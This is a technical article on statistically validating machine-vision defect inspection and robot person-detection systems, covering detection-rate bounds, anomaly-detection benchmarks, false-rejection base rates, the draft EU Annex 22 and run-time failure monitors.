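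0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

A system that detects 90% of cracks has about a 4.7% chance of detecting all 29 cracks in a test. Since this is below 5%, 29 detections out of 29 support a claim of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure bound with a 10% limit on misses. A manufacturer who wants to allow one miss needs to test 46 cracks. In both cases, the claim still allows one crack in ten to escape.

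Neither approach guarantees that the method will find every larger crack, because each crack size has its own probability of being missed. ASTM (2023) warns of this in its definition of a detectable size.

### Planted particles and the Knapp test

Drug manufacturers instead compare inspection systems with trained people doing the same job. The usual method goes back to *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (Knapp and Kushner, 1980), where "parenteral" refers to injected drugs. In a worked example from A3P (2023), a pharmaceutical industry association, a manufacturer prepared a kit of containers with particles of various types and sizes, including pieces of piston seal from 50 to 1,000 micrometres. Five inspectors each examined the kit ten times, which gave 50 results for every container.

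The share of inspections in which people rejected a container determines its zone:

| Rejected by people | Zone |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Acceptance |
| 30% to below 70% | Grey |
| 70% or more | Reject |

The manual reject zone efficiency is the average rate at which human inspectors reject the containers in the reject zone. An inspection machine then examines the same containers and must do at least as well. According to PharmTech (2021), the acceptance criteria in the US guideline on visible particles are based on this test.

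The Knapp test allows for the fact that nobody detects small particles every time, but its average can hide a type of defect that a machine usually misses. Suppose people reject four containers 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, an average of 85%. A machine that always rejects three of them and rejects the fourth only 40% of the time has the same average. If the fourth contains a glass splinter and the others contain fibres, the machine passes even though it misses most glass splinters of that kind. The 50 inspections of each container are also nearly identical, so they don't count as independent tests.

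The choice of containers in the test kit matters as much as the pass mark. Posset, of Roche Diagnostics, explains in *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection* that manufacturers also run a function test before and after each batch. This test usually uses defects that the machine should always detect, such as missing stoppers or particles 1,000 micrometres across. Passing it shows that the cameras are working, but is weak evidence that the machine can detect small particles. Manufacturers also have to include good containers, since an inspector who rejected everything would find every planted defect. GMP Navigator's *Visual Inspection Guide* (2025) records that an earlier revision added a false-reject rate to the qualification of human inspectors for this reason.

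### Where planted defects mislead a learned system

A POD curve is useful only if size largely determines how hard a defect is to find. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested this for a neural network trained only on images of good products. INP-Former extracts the typical patterns from each image, uses them to reconstruct it, and treats badly reconstructed areas as suspicious. They expected large defects to be harder to detect because such defects leave fewer normal areas from which to extract patterns, but anomaly scores rose with defect size. The rank correlation was 0.79 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, where 1 would mean that a larger defect always scores higher. Size therefore matters, but it leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained, and part of the correlation may reflect differences between product types.

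Some defects have no meaningful size. A pack with one bottle missing may look flawless, and a camera can detect the problem only by comparing the number of bottles with the number expected.

A learned system's detection rate can also have a ceiling below 100%, which the logistic curve does not model. Suppose that 3% of cracks, whatever their length, follow a machining mark and the network mistakes them for part of it. Detection then levels off at 97%, while the fitted curve continues towards 100%. A set of 60 test cracks has a 16% chance of containing none of this kind. According to ASTM, the analysis is valid only if the model represents the data adequately, but checking this would not reveal the problem if the set contained no such cracks.

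Planted defects can differ from natural ones in ways that people hardly notice. A sawn notch is wider than a fatigue crack, whose faces may touch. If a technician makes every test scratch with the same tool, the network may learn to recognize that tool's marks. A manufacturer can check for this by keeping every natural defect it finds and testing the system on them. Suppose the system detects 95% of planted defects but misses 3 of the first 10 natural ones. If it were equally good at both, three or more misses in ten would happen only about 1% of the time. Even ten natural defects can therefore be enough to refute a claim of a high detection rate, though they are far too few to prove it.

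A new type of defect has no curve. If a supplier changes an adhesive and it starts to form bubbles, the results for cracks and scratches don't show how well the system detects bubbles. Anomaly detectors such as INP-Former need no examples of defects, so they could in principle detect the bubbles. Recent benchmarks have tested how well they do this.

### From near-perfect scores to hard datasets

MVTec AD, released in 2019 by the machine-vision company MVTec, was the standard benchmark for years. It has 15 categories, such as screws, pills and leather, with 3,629 training images of good products and 1,725 test images. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. The best methods now score above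 99%.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. The dataset has more than 8,000 high-resolution images in eight categories, with transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects, defect-free products that vary widely, and changes in lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers for most of the test set secret, so developers have to submit their results to a server.

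*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on this dataset. Teams could submit only twice a week, which limited tuning on the test. They also had to choose a threshold and mark each pixel as defective or not. The score, F1, combines precision and recall, both counted in pixels. The winner scored 53.8% in the original lighting and 51.4% in mixed lighting, while the best earlier method scored 21.8% and 9.0%. A badly drawn outline around a defect also lowers the score, so the winner didn't necessarily miss nearly half of the defects.

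*Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) presents Amazon's dataset of 238,421 images of retail goods in its warehouses. The images show 48,376 different items lying in trays in random positions. Three people labelled each of about 100,000 images, of which 29,316 show a defect such as a crushed box, a tear or a spill. Each labelled image comes with one to three other images of the same item, usually undamaged. No item appears in both the training and the test set.

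| Dataset | System | Defective examples in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | INP-Former | none | 99.7% |
| MVTec AD 2, public test | INP-Former | none | 63.4% |
| Kaputt | PatchCore, an anomaly detector | none | 54.7% |
| Kaputt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model | five, in its instructions | 57.0% |
| Kaputt | Vision transformer, an image-classifying network | 1% of the training set | 74.4% |
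| Kaputt | Vision transformer | tens of thousands | 94.3% |

Liang and Osorio Rivera got the INP-Former results by retraining the same method on each dataset. Lighting explains only a small part of its fall from 99.7% to 63.4%. It averaged only 68% even in regular lighting, so most of the difficulty must come from the objects and defects themselves. On plastic wall plugs, it did slightly worse than guessing. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each version on the new dataset only once, so small differences could be chance, but a 36-point drop is far too large for that.

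Settings chosen on the old benchmark didn't carry over to the new one either. INP-Former normally summarises each image with six patterns, which works well on MVTec AD. On MVTec AD 2, a single pattern located defects better on both the public and secret images. A manufacturer who copies the published setting may therefore get a worse system than necessary.

The anomaly detectors failed on Kaputt for a different reason. Höfer and colleagues found that they often reacted to harmless differences in how an item looked. In Amazon's trays, the same book may lie on its front or its back, and its cover may have changed since the last delivery. Because most good items there also look new, novelty is a poor sign of a defect. In a factory that makes one kind of screw, by contrast, nearly every visible difference from a good screw is a defect.

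Training on defects greatly improved detection, but only with more defect images than most manufacturers have. When 1% of the training images showed defects, the AUROC fell from 94.3% to 74.4%. Even the fully trained network struggled with missing units and with rare defect types such as spills. The general-purpose model dates from 2024 and received reduced images, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

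Scores on Kaputt may also be too high for defects that are hard to see, because Amazon's staff and a classifier picked out many of the defective items.

### One defect in 100,000

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false rejections when defects are rare. Take a line on which one item in 100,000 is defective. The system detects 99% of defects and wrongly rejects 1% of good items. In 10 million items:

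| | Items | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 100 | 99 |
| Good | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

The system rejects about 1,000 good items for each defect it catches. If π is the share of defective items, d the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate, the chance that a rejected item is really defective is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f],

which here is about 0.1%.

Many companies have people re-examine the rejected items. On a line that makes 100,000 items a day, a reviewer would see about 1,000 good items and one defective one. After so many good items, the reviewer may well pass the defective one too. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the defects they are shown, overall detection drops from 99% to 79%. *A Novel Inspection System For Variable Data Printing Using Deep Learning* (2020) warns that on fast printing presses, a false-alarm rate of even 0.1% can lead operators to ignore the system or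 switch it off.

False rejections can also hide a failing process. If a worn tool raises the share of defective items a hundredfold, to one in 1,000, the reject rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. A slightly dimmer lamp could raise the reject rate by the same amount. But the share of all items that are defective and pass inspection also rises a hundredfold, from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, even though the detector works as well as before.

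Raising the rejection threshold reduces the reviewers' work but lets more defects through. At a setting that rejected 1% of good items, the best network on Kaputt found only 59% of the defects. Höfer and colleagues also report a setting at which it found 97.7% of them and half of all rejections were correct. About 32% of the test items were defective, so this setting wrongly rejected roughly 46% of the good ones. At that rate, a line with one defect in 100,000 items would reject about 47,000 good items for each defect caught.

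For a dangerous defect, the manufacturer should therefore set the required detection rate first, then measure how often the system rejects good items at that rate. To bring the ratio down to ten wrongly rejected good items per detected defect at 99% detection, the system may reject only about one good item in 10,000. This limit is easy to test because good items are plentiful, and about 30,000 of them without a false rejection are enough to support it. Kaputt's test set has fewer than 7,000 good items, which is too few even if the system rejects none of them.

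If no threshold meets both requirements, a second inspection of the rejected items can help. An X-ray machine that also detects 99% of defects and wrongly rejects 1% of good items would cut the number of good items rejected per defect caught from about 1,000 to about ten, but it would lower overall detection to 98%. This works only if the two machines make different mistakes. A second camera with the same software would probably reject the same good items again. The second inspection also can't catch a defect that the first one passed.

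### The draft European rules for drug manufacturing

The EU's proposed Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, part of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), would turn many of these concerns into guidance for drug manufacturers. European regulators drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspection authorities, and invited comments from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

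IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October 2026, still describes Annex 22 as a consultation draft. Until regulators adopt it, manufacturers rely on the general rules for computer systems in Annex 11, whose last substantial update was in 2011, according to the European Pharmaceutical Review.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from critical inspections. The European Medicines Agency is reassessing this exclusion after objections in the consultation and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

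The requirements for test data are strict:

- The data should cover all common and rare variations in the intended use, with subgroups such as the type and severity of defect.
- Each subgroup should be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence.
- Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests should confirm the labels.
- Developers must not have used the test data in training, and if the data come from a shared pool, they must never have had access to them.
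- Physical objects in the final test should not have served in training, unless the features are independent.
- Manufacturers should avoid generated test data, such as images from generative AI, or fully justify their use.

Under the rule on physical objects, a supplier who has trained a machine on a Knapp kit of planted particles normally needs a different kit for the final test. The draft sets no sample sizes, but the rule on subgroups can require large ones. If a manufacturer distinguishes 20 types of particle and wants to show 90% detection of each with 95% confidence, it must test 580 defective containers and the machine must catch them all. For 99% detection, the number rises to 5,980.

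The new system must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so manufacturers must first measure how well their human inspectors find defects. They can do this with a Knapp test. But if those inspectors often miss glass splinters, a machine that misses just as many could still meet this requirement.

The draft suggests an "undecided" result for items on which the model has very low confidence. This could keep some unfamiliar defects out of the accepted batch, but only if the model's confidence falls on those items. Undecided items also add to the reviewers' work. If 1% of 100,000 containers a day are undecided, people have to examine another 1,000. Because test data can't deliberately include defects that nobody knows about yet, the draft also expects manufacturers to check regularly whether images from the line still resemble those they tested the model on.

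## Detecting unfamiliar objects during operation

Software that marks an item "undecided", as the draft Annex 22 suggests, is a simple run-time monitor. It checks during operation whether the system can rely on its own output. An inspection machine can pass an undecided item to a person, and a robot can slow down or stop. The safety claim then depends less on tests that someone ran beforehand. Let p be the probability that the detector misses a person, and m the share of those misses in which the monitor raises no timely alarm. The robot then keeps driving towards the person in a share

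p × m

of encounters. If a detector misses 1 in 100 people in unusual clothing and the monitor catches nine in ten of those misses, 1 in 1,000 remains. But someone has to measure m, which the usual benchmarks don't do.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a robot monitor in general terms, as a system that calculates a score from everything the robot has observed and done so far and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. The paper measures how often the monitor raises an alarm in runs that succeed and how long it takes, on average, to raise one in runs that fail. The average includes only detected failures, so a monitor that misses half of all failures can still have a short average detection time.

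### How monitors recognise unfamiliar input

| Method | Input | Calculation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Class scores for each pixel or box | Highest softmax percentage | No class scores highly |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several separately trained networks | Spread between the outputs | The networks disagree |
| Feature distance | Values inside the detector's network | Distance from the values for training images | The distance is large |
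| Class-free detection | Distance measurements or successive images | Points above the floor, or pixels that changed | Something solid or moving is in the way |
| Vision-language monitor | Images and written instructions | A large model's answer | The answer reports a problem |

Confidence scores require no extra computation because the detector already calculates them. But the detector classified the worker under the silver rescue blanket as a pallet with 94% confidence, and a person it misses completely may have no box and therefore no score. A segmentation network avoids the second problem by assigning a class to every pixel.

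In an ensemble, four networks might score the same patch of an image 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for "person". The standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.01 for scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 on an ordinary worker. An alarm that triggers above 0.1 would flag only the first patch. However, networks that learned from the same images often miss the same objects. If all four scored a kneeling worker 0.02, the standard deviation would be zero and the alarm would not trigger.

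Feature distance uses the list of internal values, or features, z, that a network calculates from an image. The Mahalanobis distance D compares them with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

With one feature, the distance D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, an unusual combination of ordinary values also gives a large D. The method fails if the network calculates nearly the same features for a silvered suit as for a steel rack.

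Class-free detection finds obstacles without a list of known objects. For example, software can fit a plane to the floor in a 3D scan and treat any cluster of points more than 5 centimetres above it as an obstacle. This detects a silvered suit as long as the scanner gets an echo from it, but misses a hand lying flat on the floor because the hand is below the 5-centimetre limit. The motion detection that Kurzidem and colleagues added as a fallback also works without a list, as long as the person moves.

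*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a vision-language monitor for a robot arm. The model receives a video of the task so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It must describe how the robot and the relevant objects are moving before classifying the situation. The robot keeps moving while the model produces its answer. This may be fast enough for noticing that the arm has dropped a cup, but the robot must respond faster when a person steps into its path.

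### Benchmark results

Fishyscapes, an early benchmark for road scenes, requires a score for every pixel. One part contains foreign objects pasted into street images, and the other, Lost & Found, contains real objects lying on roads. Researchers report average precision (AP) and a false-alarm rate, here the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists results for older methods:

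| Method | Year | Pasted objects: AP | Pasted objects: false alarms | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2017 | 26.8% | 23.3% | 40.3% | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2018 | 27.4% | 11.7% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| RPL | 2023 | 92.5% | 0.9% | 70.6% | 2.5% |

The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark followed, with one track for large unusual objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on the obstacle track. Its method estimates how common each region's features are in ordinary street scenes, then uses SAM3, a model that divides images into objects, to give each object one score. The obstacle track now looks almost solved, but the same methods do much worse on ISSU, a newer road benchmark. The ISSU figures below cover obstacles in its temporal subset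 and come from methods trained on a different dataset.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan: AP | SegmentMeIfYouCan: false alarms | ISSU: AP | ISSU: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1% | 0.1% | 37.9% | 87.9% |
| UNO | 93.2% | 0.2% | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 0.3% | 84.3% | 10.8% |
| SAFe | 95.5% | 0.04% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels on ISSU, UNO would also have to flag nine-tenths of the ordinary pixels, which makes it unusable at that setting. The newer methods perform much better, perhaps because they use networks pre-trained on far more varied images. But even SAFe's AP is only 28.7% on larger unusual objects in the same subset.

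It is also hard to tell from pixel scores how often a machine would stop. In a 2-megapixel image, 0.04% is about 800 pixels, enough for one false object measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Because large objects have more pixels, a method can catch 95% of all unusual pixels and still miss several small objects completely. On a related benchmark that scored whole objects and required 50% overlap, SAFe's AP on road obstacles was 66.7%.

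A higher AP doesn't necessarily make a monitor safer either. On Lost & Found, adding SAM3 raised SAFe's AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 2.5% to 11.0%. The full method takes 7.7 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels more than 9 metres in that time. The method also suppresses alarms in anything that SAM3 labels as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky, and a warehouse would need a different list.

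Vision-language models have helped on these benchmarks too. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AP 6.4 points higher than an earlier method's on large unusual objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that reaches an AP of 92.8% on such objects without retraining a network.

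Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect in laser scans. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, introduced a dataset of road scenes with unexpected objects. Some occurred naturally in traffic, and others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, were deliberately placed. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives results for an ensemble on the validation scenes. The ensemble's AUROC is high, at 90.9%, but its AP is only 6.9%, and it found just 17.7% of the unexpected objects. False alarms among the many ordinary points outnumber the real finds, as they do on a production line with few defects.

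### Unfamiliar input and missed people

A detector may easily find a blue crate that is new to it but miss an ordinary worker half hidden behind a rack. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore argues that testers should judge monitors by how many of the system's errors they catch. Very good results at recognising unfamiliar input can give a false impression of safety.

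*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor directly on a person detector's misses. The monitor converts the detector's features and those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, into two vectors of 64 numbers each and measures the angle between them. A large angle means that the detector has probably missed someone. The threshold allows the monitor to reject 5% of the images in which the detector found everybody.

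The detector found 64.3% of all people in everyday photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The new monitor had an AUROC of 92.9%, while three feature-based methods had AUROCs of 52.5% to 54.3%, barely better than guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because the other three were not trained on examples of misses.

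The monitor helped much less on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, recall in the images it accepted rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in them. Averaged over six domains, including sketches and cartoons, recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and new domains, but its results don't support that.

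### Testing the monitor

At ten frames a second, a robot processes 36,000 frames an hour. If each false alarm stops the machine, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 36 stops an hour. The 5% rate that Zimmermann and colleagues allow would falsely flag 1,800 frames an hour. Consecutive false alarms often have the same cause, so there may be fewer separate stops, but no warehouse would accept close to this many.

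Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. Suppose the monitor's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary frames and on 4 for frames with an unfamiliar object. The AUROC is then 99.8%.

| Permitted false alarms | Threshold | Unfamiliar frames without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 36 an hour | 3.1 | 18% |
| 1 in an eight-hour shift | 4.5 | 69% |

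A monitor can thus score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still miss most unfamiliar objects at a usable setting. Requiring several alarms in a row removes brief false alarms but, as with detections, delays the response. A remedy with fewer drawbacks is to make each alarm less disruptive. The robot can slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists, because at 0.3 metres per second it stops within 12 centimetres, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared.

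Measuring m also requires many different kinds of test object. If a developer photographs ten kinds of odd object 30 times each, the 300 images count as only ten independent tests, and they cover only objects similar to the ten the developer thought of.

A better test uses objects that turn up after the developer has frozen the monitor, such as the new types in a Good–Turing log. An independent camera has to record them, as with exposure counts. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of the detector's misses, it must catch all of 29 misses. If the detector misses one new type in five, the log needs about 145 new types to include 29 misses. If each robot meets a new type every 500 hours, twenty robots would take almost nine months to meet that many. That is feasible, but testing a 99% claim would take more than seven years.

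### When two detectors miss the same person

A second detector can act as a monitor too: the robot stops if either detector reports a person. If each misses 1 encounter in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one encounter in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses coincide with the other's, they both miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

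Such an overlap can arise even if the detectors share no parts or training data. Suppose dense dust affects 1% of encounters, each detector misses 10% of people in dust, and neither misses anyone in clear air. Each detector then misses 1 in 1,000 people overall. If their misses in dust are independent, both detectors miss 1% of people there, or 1 in 10,000 people overall.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some overlap. They propose three subsystems that use different technology, and the car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them do. If the probability that any two miss together is at most c times the product of their individual miss probabilities, and each misses at most p, the combination misses at most

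3 × c × p².

With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1, the bound is 3 in 10 billion. They conclude that around 100,000 examples per subsystem could replace the billion needed to test the whole system. With c at 100, as in the dust example, the bound is a hundred times higher and exceeds their target of one in a billion. They give good physical reasons to expect c to be small, for example that bad weather disturbs cameras while metal objects disturb radar, but they don't measure c.

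To measure the overlap, a tester has to record the same encounters with both detectors and establish who was there from a third source, such as a fixed camera and human reviewers. In 30,000 encounters, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 people misses about 30. If the second detector finds all 30, its probability of missing a person the first one missed is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the first detector's miss rate gives a joint miss rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. The zero-failure formula gives the same limit for 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. Using two detectors therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests needed unless someone can justify independence in another way, as Butler and Finelli found for software.

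Refuting independence is much easier. The tester can collect 30 of the first detector's misses from dusty aisles, simulations and old logs, and check the second detector on each. If the second detector also misses three of them, independence is no longer credible, because the expected number under independence is 0.03.

Duplicate hardware protects against a crashed processor. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs two processing units in parallel so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts. But two units that run the same network on similar images miss the same objects.

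### Fixed cameras around the robot

A camera on the ceiling can provide a view that the robot's own sensors lack, for example over a raised fork or behind a pallet. The chip maker NVIDIA calls this outside-in safety. A driverless forklift could, for instance, adjust its speed to what is happening behind a blind corner. NVIDIA's blueprint, a set of software that other companies can adapt, was part of the robot-safety platform it launched in June 2026. As NVIDIA describes it, the blueprint works in four steps:

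1. Software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images, and reports events such as a person entering a loading area.
2. A monitor checks whether the camera images are still reliable.
3. Another program combines events from several cameras, discards late ones and passes on those with high confidence.
4. A decision program on a separate part of the processor tells the robot to stop or change speed, or temporarily mutes the robot's own safety functions.

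A worker in unusual clothing produces a low-confidence detection, which the third step could discard unless the integrator sets a lower threshold for people.

Muting is the bigger concern because it lets a learned detector turn off protection. In NVIDIA's main example, a forklift loads a trailer whose walls keep triggering its sensors. The system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions when the cameras show nobody in the loading area and reactivates them when a worker enters. Suppose a worker enters once every five hours while the functions are muted. To keep missed entries to one in a million hours, the cameras could miss at most 1 entry in 200,000, and showing that would take about 600,000 tests without a miss. Letting the cameras only request stops would avoid this risk, but the trailer walls would still trigger the forklift's sensors.

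NVIDIA presents its monitor as a safeguard against conditions outside the training data, but its technical page *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a narrower check. During installation, the monitor learns each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour, and it later reports large departures from them. This helps find a fogged lens or a failed lamp, but a kneeling worker in a silvered suit hardly changes these values for the whole image. If the hall is dim during installation, the monitor also learns dim light as normal, even if the person detector was never trained on it.

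NVIDIA's *Release Notes* also describe version 1.3 of the software as an early-access release with some features that shouldn't be used in production. One preview component checks whether the perception software is still working. If it reports a fault, the decision program logs new events without acting on them and doesn't command a safe state. If this happened while the forklift's safety functions were muted, a worker's arrival might not reactivate them. NVIDIA states that it hasn't validated this behaviour for safety use, and integrators can leave the component out.

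Suppliers still make broad claims. NVIDIA promises higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage, and FORT Robotics (2026), which builds on the blueprint, says the approach can prevent safety incidents. Neither announcement gives a miss rate, a false-alarm rate or a response time. The independent evidence so far concerns design. NVIDIA says TÜV Rheinland inspected the trailer-loading concept, and Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the underlying platform for certification readiness. Such an inspection can find a missing fallback, but it doesn't measure how often the cameras miss a kneeling worker.

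### Keeping the claim current

Even fixed cameras that don't control anything can provide evidence by recording near misses that a robot's own log may omit, such as when a person is within the robot's stopping distance and it isn't braking.

Operators of a small fleet learn more about the kinds of failure than about their rates. Suppose twenty robots have a total of four near misses in a typical year, then eight in the year after a software update. The rate may have doubled, but even if it hadn't changed, eight or more would occur by chance in about 5% of years. Two near misses in three months, when one was expected, would be very weak evidence of a change. Each near miss still deserves an investigation, because a single case can reveal an object or posture that the tests left out. Incident reports from other sites can also reveal such gaps. For example, staff who read about the forklift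 in Washington State can test their own site's restart logic the same day.

More frequent events can give an earlier warning. If the monitors normally raise three alarms a day across the fleet and suddenly raise 15, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the alarms are independent. A new lamp, a changed uniform or a dirty lens is a more likely cause. Staff can look at the images the same day and decide whether the safety case still applies. A fall in alarms also needs checking, because the monitor may have stopped working.

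Recorded encounters save much of the work of retesting after a software update. If the tester kept the sensor data from the 2,995 staged encounters with kneeling people, the new version can process them overnight. If it misses nobody, the result again supports the limit of 1 in 1,000, provided the developers haven't used the recordings for training or tuning. Repeatedly revising the software until it passes counts as tuning. A new camera or a different mounting height requires new recordings, and changes to the brakes or restart logic require tests on the real robot.

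Testers should also compare the two versions encounter by encounter. If the new version finds 12 people whom the old one missed but misses three whom the old one found, it's better on average but may have a new weakness. NVIDIA's latest release includes a preview tool that automates a similar check in simulation. It compares the simulated positions of people and vehicles with the system's decisions, and scores whether each alarm started and ended at the right time. A site could add each near miss to its set of simulated scenarios, so that later versions are tested on it too.
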